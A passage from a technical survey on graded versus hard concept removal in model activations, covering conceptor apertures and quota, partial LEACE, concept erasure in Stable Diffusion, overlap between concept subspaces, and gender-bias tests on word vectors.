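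The quota cannot exceed the number of fitting texts divided by the model's number of dimensions. With 200 fitting sentences, the limit is 0.087 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and 0.049 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A target of 0.1 would be impossible in both, and a target of 0.04 would be moderate in Gemma-2-2B but close to full deletion in the 4,096-dimensional model.

Conceptors with equal quotas can also make different edits. Gains of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two gains of 0.5, but the first pair nearly deletes one direction, while the second halves both. A target quota sets how much a conceptor suppresses in total, but not whether any of that suppression affects the concept.

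### When the gains are nearly all one

At α = 10, the May conceptors had already lost most of their gradation. The table gives the sums of gains that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues obtained, averaged over layers. The maximum possible sum is 200.

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 196.4 | 197.7 | 188.7 |
| Political leaning | 197.3 | 197.9 | 191.5 |
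| Depression | 197.8 | 198.3 | 193.8 |

The complements would leave an average of 0.9 to 5.7 percent of the component along each of the 200 possible directions. If some sentences added no new direction, the true maximum would be below 200 and the conceptors would be even closer to hard projectors.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that the increase from sentiment to depression reflects depression's greater complexity. The differences are small, at most 1.4 in the Gemma models and 5.1 in Qwen. Since most gains are already close to 1, the sum depends mainly on how many of the weakest directions fall near or below the threshold of 0.01, and those directions are the least likely to carry much information about the concept.

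They used α = 10 to measure quota. For steering, they searched nine apertures from 0.001 to 10, so the result doesn't mean that their steering experiments used hard projectors. But anyone who copied the 10 into I − C would come very close to hard removal of up to 200 dimensions. The sum of the gains shows this immediately, so it is worth reporting alongside α.

### Quota as a guide to the layer

The same measurements were also used to choose which layer to edit. The usual method is to train a probe at every layer and pick the layer where the probe performs best. In May, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues proposed using the quota instead, which requires no probe training and takes less than 30 seconds on one GPU.

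They compared the quota at each layer with the performance of probes trained on six public datasets. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. Across the three models, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.96. The lowest correlation came from a clinical depression dataset, on which probes were only slightly better than chance at every layer. The correlations for the other five datasets were all at least 0.71.

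A simpler measure, the share of variance in the top ten directions, did about as well in Gemma-2-2B but failed in Qwen, where its correlations never exceeded 0.30. Qwen's activations vary mostly along a few directions, so this share barely changes between layers. The quota remained informative for apertures between 2 and 50.

A correlation can be high even when the differences involved are very small. The correlation of 0.96 came from Qwen on a dataset of Reddit posts about depression, where the AUC was between about 0.96 and 0.99 at every layer, so the choice of layer would hardly have mattered.

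In November, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models. The correlation between quota and probe performance averaged 0.789 over 30 combinations of model and dataset. It dropped to 0.205 after they adjusted for smooth trends with depth, and was 0.216 when they also adjusted for total variance. Most of the correlation apparently comes from quota and probe performance both changing gradually through the network. Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B kept moderate correlations of 0.496 and 0.479.

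In practice, picking the layer with the highest quota gave an AUC 1.7 points lower, on average, than using the middle layer. So the quota is a weak guide to where a probe works best. It is probably an even weaker guide to where removal works best, because the model may not use a concept at a layer where a probe easily finds it.

### Searching for the best behavior

The most common way to choose the aperture α is a grid search, in which researchers try many values and keep the one with the best results. This measures the outcome they care about, and the units of α don't matter as long as the grid covers the right range. In his thesis, Postmus started with powers of ten from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ and then refined the search, but he searched only on the antonym task and used the same aperture for five other tasks.

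When a search covers many settings, the best score is also partly luck. For each layer, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared 63 settings (nine apertures times seven ways of applying the conceptor) on 50 prompts. They scored each setting by the share of prompts on which a classifier rated the steered answer higher on the target concept than the unsteered one. If no setting had any effect and the results were independent, the best of the 63 would still score about 0.66 on average.

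The best scores in Gemma-2-2B were 0.82 for sentiment and 0.74 for political leaning. On 500 other prompts, conceptors scored 0.68 and 0.53. Sentiment steering clearly still worked in the larger test, but most of the apparent effect on political leaning disappeared.

Choosing the aperture for removal by behavior alone is unsafe, because an edit that makes a model incoherent may also stop it from agreeing with users' mistakes. A search for the lowest sycophancy score could therefore end at an aperture that ruins the model. In the May experiments, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues flagged settings whose answers averaged more than twice the normal length, which catches endless repetition. A removal search would need a broader check, because a model can lose knowledge or skills and still write answers of normal length.

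The best aperture for a concept may also depend on the amount of data, rather than being fixed. In November, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether a conceptor could clean up noisy estimates of the difference between two classes, choosing λ on groups of texts outside the test. With one sentence per class, shrinking 20 directions always gave a lower error than a hard projection onto the same 20. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 0.600 with shrinking and 0.950 with projection, where 1 is the unfiltered error. With the largest sentiment samples, the unfiltered estimates were better than the conceptor's in all 20 conditions. However, the experiment concerns C rather than I − C.

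### The strongest removal within a damage budget

A safer search sets a limit on damage and then removes as much as that limit allows. *MANCE* uses this rule to compare erasure methods. Each experiment has a target, such as gender, and a control, such as profession. The steps are as follows:

1. Train a probe for the control on the original activations and another on the edited ones.
2. Count the drop in accuracy as damage. If accuracy rises, the damage is zero.
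3. Discard every edit whose damage exceeds the budget, which is 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points.
4. From the remaining edits, choose the one that brings a new probe for the target closest to the majority-class guess.

If no edit meets the budget, the experiment counts as not covered. This matters when comparing average leakage, because a method that succeeds only on easy cases can appear to leave very little.

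*MANCE* applies this rule to the successive steps of iterative methods, but the rule would work for apertures too. Changing the aperture α doesn't change the eigenvectors, so trying many values takes little extra computation. Choosing candidates by how much of the top direction they leave would make more sense than using a fixed list. The aperture that leaves a fraction h of a direction with variance r is √((1/h − 1)/r). Candidates that leave 90, 50, 20 and 5 percent of the top direction would be comparable across models and layers.

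In the two-coordinate example, limiting how much occupation may shrink also limits how much of gender can be removed. When the fitting texts differed mainly in gender, the variances were 2 for gender and 0.5 for occupation. If occupation may shrink by at most 20 percent, the smallest permitted λ is 2, which leaves half of the gender component. Tightening the limit to 10 percent requires λ = 4.5 and leaves 69 percent of it. Cutting gender to 5 percent of its original size would leave only 17 percent of occupation. LEACE deletes gender in this example without changing occupation, so a tight limit can also show that a conceptor is the wrong tool.

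The probes in the original rule are a poor fit for conceptors. At any finite aperture, every gain of I − C is above zero, so a linear probe trained after the edit with no penalty on large weights can undo the shrinkage, as it could when the gender coordinate was halved. The measured damage and leakage would then hardly depend on α. It is more useful to measure them with components that are not retrained after the edit, such as an existing profession classifier or the later layers of the language model, where damage is the loss of accuracy at predicting words.

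*MANCE* uses its validation texts only to decide when to stop training the probes. It appears to use its test texts both to choose the edit and to report the result, which would make the reported leakage somewhat too low. Choosing the aperture on validation texts and reporting its damage and leakage on new ones would avoid this problem. The test set for the text experiments has 2,400 examples, so the sampling error of an accuracy score can be about one point, as large as the strictest budget. A larger test set would reduce this error.

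A budget also protects only the capabilities that are measured. An aperture that leaves profession accuracy intact may still harm grammar or factual recall, particularly because I − C weakens many directions a little instead of deleting a few. For an edit inside a language model, the controls should therefore include ordinary text unrelated to the concept, as well as the attribute most likely to suffer.

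## Partial least-squares erasure

LEACE can also remove a concept partially. Its original form requires the covariance between activations and labels to be exactly zero. Replacing this requirement with a penalty makes the removal graded, while the labels still determine which directions are edited. Graded removal therefore doesn't require a conceptor fitted by variance.

### From a constraint to a penalty

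Take activations x whose mean is already zero, and let μ now stand for the weight of the penalty instead of the mean. The task is to find the matrix P that minimizes

E‖Px − x‖² + μ‖PΣxz‖².

The first term is the average squared edit, which *LEACE* also minimizes. The second is the squared size of the cross-covariance that remains after the edit. Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives (P − I)Σ + μPΣxzΣxzᵀ = 0, so

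P = Σ(Σ + μΣxzΣxzᵀ)⁻¹.

With two classes and one 0-or-1 label, Σxz is a single vector s, and the Sherman–Morrison formula turns the solution into

P = I − β · ssᵀΣ⁻¹/κ, where κ = sᵀΣ⁻¹s and β = μκ/(1 + μκ).

At β = 1, this is the LEACE matrix. For any finite penalty, the best edit is therefore the LEACE edit multiplied by β, and it leaves a fraction 1 − β of the difference between the class means. P is invertible when β < 1, so a new linear probe can undo the edit, as Razdan and Balamurugan show for the conceptor's complement.

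The number κ is how much of the label's variance the best linear predictor explains. For two classes of equal size, it cannot exceed ¼. In the two-feature example from the section on LEACE, κ is 1/6, so a penalty of μ = 24 gives β = 0.8. If the predictor explained a tenth of the label's variance, κ would be 1/40 and the same penalty would give β = 0.375. A fixed penalty therefore removes a larger fraction of a concept that is easier to predict.

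Doubling every activation leaves κ unchanged, because s doubles while Σ quadruples. A given μ therefore has the same meaning at every layer, unlike a given aperture. Choosing β directly is simpler in practice.

With more than two classes, let A = WΣxz be the whitened cross-covariance. The solution becomes

P = W⁻¹(I − C)W, with C = AAᵀ(AAᵀ + μ⁻¹I)⁻¹.

C is a conceptor with aperture √μ that uses AAᵀ in place of R. Its gains depend on how strongly each whitened direction covaries with the labels, not on how much the activations vary along it. Suppose AAᵀ has an eigenvalue of 0.2 for the contrast between medical and legal jobs and 0.02 for a subtler contrast between two kinds of doctor. With μ = 20, the edit removes 80 percent of the first contrast and 29 percent of the second.

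For two classes, the penalized edit matches the adjustable-strength version of LEACE that Gaintseva and colleagues published. They don't derive the strength from a penalty, but one of their theorems justifies it in another way. The theorem gives the smallest affine edit that changes the cross-covariance to a prescribed value, and setting that value to 1 − β times the original gives partial LEACE. With several classes, partial LEACE removes the same fraction of every contrast, whereas the penalized edit removes more of the strong ones.

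### The last fifth costs the most

Partial LEACE moves each activation a fraction β of the way to its fully erased position, so the average squared edit is β² times that of full LEACE. Removing the first fifth of the gap between the class means takes 4 percent of the full squared edit. Removing four fifths takes 64 percent, so the last fifth accounts for the remaining 36 percent.

The same rule applies to any hard eraser r, including the task-preserving one from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, if the partial edit is (1 − β)x + βr(x). Erasers differ in how much they change the activations at full strength, but a given β reduces that change by the same proportion for all of them.

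*A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) has a similar result for fair regression. It studies how to predict a number, such as a salary, when the predictions should have the same distribution in every group. Unfairness is measured by the squared distance between each group's distribution of predictions and a common average distribution. If a fraction u of the original unfairness may remain, the best predictor is a weighted average of the original predictor, with weight √u, and the fully fair one, with weight 1 − √u. Its added error is (1 − √u)² times that of the fully fair predictor.

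Halving the unfairness increases prediction error by only about 8.5 percent as much as removing it entirely. This sounds better than it is, because unfairness here is a squared distance, so halving it closes only 29 percent of the gap. In the notation of partial LEACE, β is 0.29 and β² is about 0.085. These predictors may also use each person's group label and must match whole distributions across groups, while LEACE uses only the activation and matches only means.

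The shape of the trade-off curve depends on the units. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) measures both the loss of accuracy and the disparity between groups as ordinary distances, and finds that the best trade-off is a straight line. By that measure, the last fifth of an erasure accounts for a fifth of the total loss of accuracy.

Squared distance is the better guide if damage grows slowly at first and then faster. Belrose and colleagues justify it as a local approximation to measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If a small edit barely changes a model's predicted word probabilities, doubling the edit should roughly quadruple that divergence. A full erasure may be too large for the approximation to hold, so the 36 percent describes the geometry of the edit and only roughly predicts the loss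 in accuracy.

### Comparing the operators on two features

In the two-feature example, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a gap of 2. Full LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂/2 at a cost of 1.5. With β = 0.8, the edit becomes

(x₁, x₂) → (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, x₂).

Partial erasure moves the point (2, 2) to (1.2, 2), while full LEACE moves it to (1, 2). The gap shrinks to 0.4, and the squared change is 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96.

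For a conceptor fitted on the same data with α = 1, the complement is

I − C = (Σ + I)⁻¹, with rows (0.375, −0.125) and (−0.125, 0.375).

It changes the difference between the class means from (2, 0) to (0.75, −0.25), which has a length of 0.79. The second feature had the same mean in both classes, but its means now differ by 0.25. The average squared edit is 1.94, which is larger than the average squared edit LEACE makes to erase the concept completely.

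The table compares the average squared edit of three operators when each is adjusted to leave the same gap. Partial orthogonal projection subtracts a fraction β of the component along the class difference.

| Operator | Gap of 0.79 left | Gap of 0.40 left | No gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial LEACE | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Partial orthogonal projection | 0.73 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| Conceptor complement | 1.94 | 2.94 | 4.00 (in the limit) |

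The conceptor needs an aperture of about 1.7 to reach a gap of 0.4. It closes the gap completely only in the limit of infinite aperture, where it replaces every activation with the mean.

This comparison favors partial LEACE because the two quantities in the table are the two terms it minimizes, so no affine edit of the same size can leave a smaller gap. Partial LEACE also uses the labels, while the conceptor uses only the variances. The large difference shows how much ignoring the labels hurts when the goal is to bring the class means together. A conceptor fitted on texts that vary mainly in the concept would do better.

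The table also leaves out some things that matter in a language model. Squared distance gives equal weight to changes along directions that later layers depend on and changes along directions they do not use. The gap between means does not measure differences in spread between the classes, which a conceptor may reduce and LEACE does not target.

This example also favors partial LEACE because the covariance matrix is known exactly. With 200 labeled sentences and 2,304 dimensions, a linear predictor can usually fit the labels perfectly from chance patterns in the sample. The estimate of κ then reaches its maximum, and the edit removes noise along with the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the covariance from a general sample fifty times as large as the one they use for each concept's cross-covariance.

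Their experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat suggest that accounting for the covariance helps in a real model too. They tried to turn toxicity into helpfulness, using strengths well above full erasure. At β = 5, the orthogonal-projection version lowered the average score for four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, as rated by another language model, while the LEACE version kept it at 8.47. The LEACE version also reduced toxicity slightly, from 0.371 to 0.346, while the orthogonal version raised it to 0.380. Because these strengths reverse a concept rather than weaken it, the experiment doesn't establish how much damage a partial erasure avoids.

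### Protecting other concepts

Labels for the unwanted concept can help choose better directions, and so can examples of what should stay intact. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) uses such examples to remove characters, artistic styles and celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. The method edits the vectors through which the prompt influences the image.

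A simpler method deletes the component along a target vector t, recorded from a prompt such as "Bruce Lee". This vector also contains features common to all faces, so deleting it may alter other people. Upman and colleagues therefore record the vectors of M concepts to keep, use them as the rows of a matrix B, and replace t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t.

BᵀB/M is the second-moment matrix of the concepts to keep, so d equals (I − C)t up to a constant factor, where C is the conceptor of those concepts with λ = γ. The graded operator acts on the direction of removal rather than on the activations. It shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts share, and the edit then deletes the activations' component along d.

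When γ is large, d points along t and the method is the same as the simpler one. As γ approaches zero, d becomes the part of t perpendicular to all the kept vectors, and the edit leaves those vectors unchanged.

The table shows the effect of γ when erasing two celebrities. The CLIP score measures how well the images match the erased name, so a lower score means stronger removal. Without any edit, the score is about 30 for both celebrities. FID measures how much the images of another celebrity changed, so lower is also better.

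| γ | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Tom Cruise, FID | Melania Trump, CLIP score | Anne Hathaway, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler method (γ → ∞) | 18.95 | 11.72 | 22.33 | 6.93 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 | 20.99 | 5.33 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 | 21.17 | 5.64 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 | 21.59 | 5.09 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 | 29.39 | 4.35 |
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 | 29.46 | 4.21 |

Down to γ = 0.2, protecting other faces has almost no downside, and removal is slightly stronger than with the simpler method. At 0.1, removal fails almost completely. In these tests, γ behaves more like a switch, with the change somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, than like the dial between erasing and preserving that Upman and colleagues describe. Which values of γ are useful also depends on the size of the vectors, as with aperture.

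Removal also depends on which concepts are kept. Bruce Lee's CLIP score fell to 17.19 with six kept concepts chosen to be distinct from him, but only to 22.88 when the kept concepts were closely related to him, because the method then preserved part of what it was supposed to remove. Erasing several concepts together can also weaken removal. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 for the simpler method.

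Their evidence that the new method preserves other concepts is less clear when we consider CLIP scores as well as FID. When they erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was better with the new method (7.42) than with the simpler one (8.56). But the new method lowered SpongeBob's CLIP score to 22.74 from 27.30 without any edit, while the simpler method left it at 27.25. By that measure, the new method partly erased a character it was meant to preserve. The low score may be an anomaly, because SpongeBob's score was 27.24 when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together.

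### Strength that depends on the input

Partial LEACE and conceptors remove the same fraction of a component from every activation. This can change activations unnecessarily when most inputs don't contain the concept. A simple alternative is to subtract a component only when it is positive, that is, when it points toward the concept. *RASteer* (2026) builds on such a rule for image generators. Before subtracting, it removes from the concept's direction part of what it shares with concepts to keep, with a strength set by the measured overlap.

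A one-sided rule suits concepts that are either present or absent, such as a cartoon character, better than it suits gender. In the untilted biography picture, deleting only positive vertical coordinates would move most of the women to zero and leave most of the men below it. Even at full strength, this would leave half of the gap between the group averages.

Upman and colleagues use a smoother rule, in which the fraction removed rises along an S-shaped curve as an input vector becomes more similar to the target. They prove that, for a fraction g, their edit is the smallest change that leaves 1 − g of the component along d.

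Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, apply a similar idea to the encoded prompt before image generation begins. Their method has four steps:

1. Subtract the encoding of an empty prompt from the encoding of the concept's name to get a concept vector.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and the encoded prompt.
3. Convert the similarity to a presence score between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped curve centered on a threshold chosen for the task.
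4. If the score is at least 0.5, subtract the concept vector multiplied by the score. Otherwise, leave the prompt unchanged.

The method is closer to a detector followed by full subtraction than to graded removal. In principle, a prompt with a weaker trace of the concept gets a weaker edit, but the edit jumps from nothing to half strength at the threshold, and the score reaches 0.95 at a similarity only 0.06 above it. The derivation also treats a concept as either present or absent.

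To remove several concepts, Xiong and colleagues encode the detected names together as one prompt and subtract a single vector. Subtracting separate vectors for "gull" and "sparrow" would twice remove what birds have in common.

They tested the method on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, the edit reduced how often the erased object appeared from 99.1 to 1.5 percent for simple prompts and from 87.2 to 2 percent for paraphrased ones. The model generated the other objects correctly 85.6 percent of the time, down from 87.3 percent. The system also checked the finished image for the object and repeated the edit if necessary, so the results don't come from the variable strength alone.

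Making the edit depend on the input helped most clearly when they erased the styles of 100 artists. On 30,000 ordinary image captions, the edited model scored the same as the unedited one on image quality and caption match, presumably because the captions almost never triggered an edit. A fixed linear edit would have affected nearly all of them. But removal depends on the detector, so a prompt that evokes the concept while staying below the threshold is not edited.

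## How much is removed and what else is damaged

An edit that runs only when the concept is present leaves unrelated inputs unchanged, but it can still damage related concepts in the texts it edits. Removing sentiment from a sentence about depression may also remove part of the model's representation of depression. The amount removed depends on the angle between the sentiment and depression directions and on the strength of the edit.

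### One removed direction and one neighbor

Let u be the removed direction and v the direction of a neighboring concept, both of length 1, with c the cosine of the angle between them. An edit of strength β turns v into v − βcu. The neighbor moves by a distance of βc, which is β²c² when squared. Its component along u shrinks from c to (1 − β)c, so its squared length falls by

c² − (1 − β)²c² = (2β − β²)c².

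At full strength, the squared distance and the loss of squared length both equal c². At half strength, the squared distance is 25 percent of its full value, while the loss of squared length is 75 percent of its full value. If a later layer reads the neighbor with fixed weights along v, the score drops from 1 to 1 − βc², so half strength causes half the full-strength drop. The table gives all three measures for c = 0.6.

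| Strength β | Squared distance moved | Squared length lost | Loss for a fixed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Half-strength removal can therefore look almost harmless or nearly as damaging as full removal, depending on the measure. The reader's score is probably the best guide inside a language model, because the later layers have fixed weights.

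The removed concept follows the same formulas with c = 1. On each measure, the neighbor's loss is c² times the target's loss at every strength β. Lowering β reduces removal and damage in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the edit more selective. A more selective edit has to use a different direction, as in Upman and colleagues' method, or depend on the input. But behavior need not change in these proportions. If a small reduction is enough to change a decision based on gender, and decisions based on the neighbor are far from their threshold, partial removal may fix the gender-based decision without affecting the others.

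A conceptor's complement can be less selective than deleting one direction, because it also weakens other directions in which the texts used to fit the conceptor vary. Suppose the target concept lies along the first axis and a neighboring concept is at (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first axis removes 36 percent of the neighbor's squared length. A complement that leaves 10 percent of the first coordinate and 50 percent of the second moves the neighbor to (0.06, 0.4), which removes 84 percent.

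The damage from LEACE depends on the angle between directions after whitening, so the ordinary cosine is not enough to predict it. In the earlier two-feature example, the second feature is at right angles to the removed direction, so orthogonal projection leaves the point (0, 1) unchanged. LEACE moves it to (0.5, 1), because it predicts the first feature from the second. An edit can be the smallest on average over the data and still change a particular neighbor more than an edit that is larger on average.

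### Overlap between sentiment, depression and political leaning

When each concept occupies several directions, the overlap between two subspaces takes the place of c². If the columns of U_A and U_B are k perpendicular directions of length 1 for each concept,

overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖²/k,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. It is also the share of squared length that the directions of A lose, on average, when an edit deletes all the directions of B. At partial strength, the loss is the overlap multiplied by 2β − β².

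In November 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the overlap between the 20 leading conceptor directions of three concepts, averaged over layers. The table lists each overlap, then the squared length that one concept's directions would keep if the other's were deleted.

| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and political leaning | Depression and political leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
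| Gemma-2-2B | 0.321 (68%) | 0.154 (85%) | 0.163 (84%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.300 (70%) | 0.134 (87%) | 0.143 (86%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.332 (67%) | 0.169 (83%) | 0.182 (82%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.318 (68%) | 0.096 (90%) | 0.108 (89%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.221 (78%) | 0.035 (97%) | 0.042 (96%) |

Sentiment and depression overlapped most at all 168 combinations of model and layer, as expected of two concepts that both involve mood. Removing the sentiment directions from Llama at half strength would reduce the squared length of the depression directions by about 24 percent, compared with 32 percent at full strength.

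Even the small overlaps are well above chance. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.005, a twentieth of the value for sentiment and political leaning. Some of the excess may come from general features of English sentences rather than from the concepts. This is a particular concern for the May 2026 measurements by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, who did not center the activations. They used ten directions per concept and found overlaps of about 0.34 for sentiment and depression and 0.19 to 0.20 for the other two pairs. If both subspaces contained the common mean, that direction alone would add 0.1 to the overlap.

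The overlap is also an average over directions, so deletion may remove more or less of the contrast that matters than the overlap suggests. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at right angles share one line, so their overlap is 0.5. If the difference between depressed and healthy texts lies in the first plane, deleting the second removes all of it when it runs along the shared line and none of it when it runs at right angles to that line.

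Other results from November give a rough idea of how selective such a deletion would be. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used tweets for and against various political proposals and figures, and compared the two sides on a topic left out of the fit. The 20 leading directions covered 30 to 74 percent of the squared length of the contrast between the sides, with an average of 52 percent over the five models. The researchers also measured how much of each activation, relative to the midpoint between the classes, passes through the conceptor when it keeps only those 20 directions. This averaged 51 percent of the squared length for one side and 52 percent for the other.

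A removal edit would subtract this part, taking away about half of the political contrast and about half of everything else that distinguishes one tweet's activation from the midpoint. Deleting only the line between the two class means would remove 23 to 25 percent of the average activation. That is a lot for one direction out of thousands, and it suggests that this line also carries plenty of variation unrelated to political stance.

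### Graded and hard removal in word and sentence vectors

Early direct comparisons of graded and hard removal used word vectors. Mu and Viswanath found that the leading principal components of word vectors largely reflect how common a word is. Their method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean vector and deletes the first few components. In *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, Liu, Ungar and Sedoc replaced the deletion with graded removal by I − C, where C is a conceptor matrix. For Word2Vec, for example, they compared deleting three components with using a conceptor of aperture 2. Fitting the conceptor only on words that appear at least 200 times in Wikipedia was faster than using the whole vocabulary and worked better.

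The main test was whether the cosine similarity of two word vectors matched human ratings of how similar the words are. Liu, Ungar and Sedoc report that the graded method consistently beat the existing alternatives, including all-but-the-top. Its largest gains over the unedited vectors were 18.86 percent on SimLex-999 and 28.34 percent on SimVerb-3500, two sets of rated word pairs, but its advantage over hard removal was smaller. The graded method also improved dialogue state tracking, in which a system records what a user has asked for.

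This is good evidence that graded weights suit word similarity, but the reason may have little to do with removing word frequency. The dot product of two vectors adds up the products of their coordinates, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. I − C shrinks those directions, which makes the others count for more. Researchers had long done something similar to vectors built from word co-occurrence counts by raising the singular values to a power below 1. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' random projections also improved word similarity without targeting any concept. Another difference between the two methods is that all-but-the-top subtracts the mean and the conceptor version does not.

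A second comparison used sentence vectors, computed as weighted averages of word vectors. The established method deleted the first principal component of the sentence vectors, assuming it captured what all sentences have in common. In *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors*, Liu, Sedoc and Ungar argued that this common part spreads across many directions, because the vectors of stop words alone span the entire space. Hard removal of that span would delete everything, but a conceptor can still suppress the directions in which stop words vary most.

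They tested both methods on pairs of sentences from clinical records, which annotators had scored for similarity. With λ fixed at 1, the conceptor version agreed better with the annotators for both sets of word vectors tested. However, they fitted the conceptor on individual words plus a list of stop words, while the hard method used only the sentence vectors and deleted just one direction. Strength is therefore only one of several differences between the two procedures.

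### Gender bias in association tests

Later work applied the same operator to social bias. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (Karve, Ungar and Sedoc, 2019) fitted conceptors on lists of gendered words, such as pronouns and pairs like "brother" and "sister", and multiplied word vectors by I − C. The paper compared this with two hard methods, deleting the top principal components and deleting a gender direction, using both fixed word vectors and vectors that depend on the sentence.

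The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether, say, career words are closer to male words and family words closer to female words. Each career or family word's score is its average cosine similarity with male words minus its average cosine similarity with female words. The effect size is the average score of the career words minus the average score of the family words, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all these words. A second version of the test used words for mathematics and the arts.

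Because WEAT divides the difference by the standard deviation, it can miss a graded reduction that would matter to a system with fixed weights, as the retrained probe can. If an edit halved every word's association with gender, it would halve both the difference and the standard deviation, and the effect size would stay the same. The effect size falls only when gender associations shrink relative to whatever else makes the words differ in their similarity to the two lists.

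*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to BERT and GPT. It used the logical operation NOT to remove bias, and AND to handle biases involving more than one attribute, such as race and gender. A separate version built the conceptor into BERT. In one comparison based on six association tests, a conceptor fitted on pronouns reduced the average absolute effect size from 0.620 to 0.486.

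The six effect sizes behind that average ranged from −0.472 to 0.949 after that edit, so one test still showed a strong association and another showed a moderate one in the opposite direction. Other settings gave averages between 0.496 and 0.680, the highest of which was above the average with no edit. The choice of words could easily account for an advantage for conceptors in such a table.

These older results favor graded removal for word and sentence similarity but are less conclusive for bias. None of them isolates the effect of graded weights, which would require comparing graded and hard removal with the same fitting texts, eigenvectors and amount of removal. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues came closest by comparing shrinking and projecting onto the same 20 directions. Shrinking did better when data were scarce, but they tested C, not I − C.

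### Suppression and incoherence in generated text

The most direct tests of conceptor suppression in language models are the AND-NOT experiments that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues reported in May 2026, which used questions with four possible answers. Suppressing the concept of LGBTQ rights while strengthening the concept of abortion made the LGBTQ-only answer less likely and raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27. But the abortion conceptor alone raised it to 0.25, so the NOT added only 0.02.

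The other pair was sentiment and political leaning. With no edit, the sentiment-only answer had a probability of 0.27 and the politics-only answer 0.28. The sentiment conceptor alone raised the sentiment-only answer to 0.28, and sentiment AND-NOT politics raised it to 0.33. But the politics-only answer stayed close to its original probability. Most of the increase came from the neutral answer, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12.

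Both results come from Gemma-2-2B, with the best setting for each method. Neither tests removing B alone, because multiplying by C AND NOT B suppresses both B and every direction that C does not keep. An experiment with I − B would show whether the model can lose a concept and otherwise answer as before.

The evidence on incoherent text has a similar limitation, since it comes from multiplying by C. Here the comparison with other steering methods depends on how one applies the conceptor:

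| Method | Settings with degenerate output | Median win rate, sentiment | Median win rate, politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor, interpolation | 13% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Conceptor, replacement | 38% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Adding the difference from random text | 30% | – | – |
| Adding the mean activation | 58% | – | – |

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the steered answer scored higher on the target concept than the unsteered one. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present conceptors as the more stable method because of the 13 percent figure. With full replacement, however, conceptors produced degenerate output more often than one of the two additive methods. Interpolation was safer than replacement, but its typical effect was weaker. The table doesn't give an exact trade-off because the medians exclude the most extreme strengths, but it fits the rule that weakening an edit reduces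 both its effect and its damage.

In November, the same group asked a language model to judge generated text from five models. Answers steered with a full conceptor expressed the target concept more strongly than unsteered answers in 47.1 percent of cases, compared with 50.1 percent for a conceptor reduced to its leading direction. The figure was 13.4 percent for adding the difference between the class means and 74.4 percent for asking for the concept in the prompt. These experiments strengthened concepts rather than removed them, but they give some reason to doubt that suppressing dozens of directions changes behavior more than suppressing one, even though the extra directions capture more of the activation.

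### LEACE and orthogonal deletion at several strengths

Gaintseva and colleagues show the trade-off between removal and damage more clearly. They erased the concept "horses" from three chat models with two edits, LEACE and orthogonal deletion of the component along the steering vector. They applied each edit to the output of every attention layer, at strengths from 1 to 5. The models answered 80 kinds of prompt, such as requests for a story or a poem about a horse, ten times each. Llama-3.1-8B rated how relevant each answer was to the concept, from 0 to 10. To measure damage, they used the same prompts with motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators in place of horses.

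Each cell of the table gives the score for horses, followed by the average for the other five concepts.

| Strength β | Llama-2 7B, LEACE | Llama-2 7B, orthogonal | Qwen2.5 14B, LEACE | Qwen2.5 14B, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| 1 | 8.5 / 8.4 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
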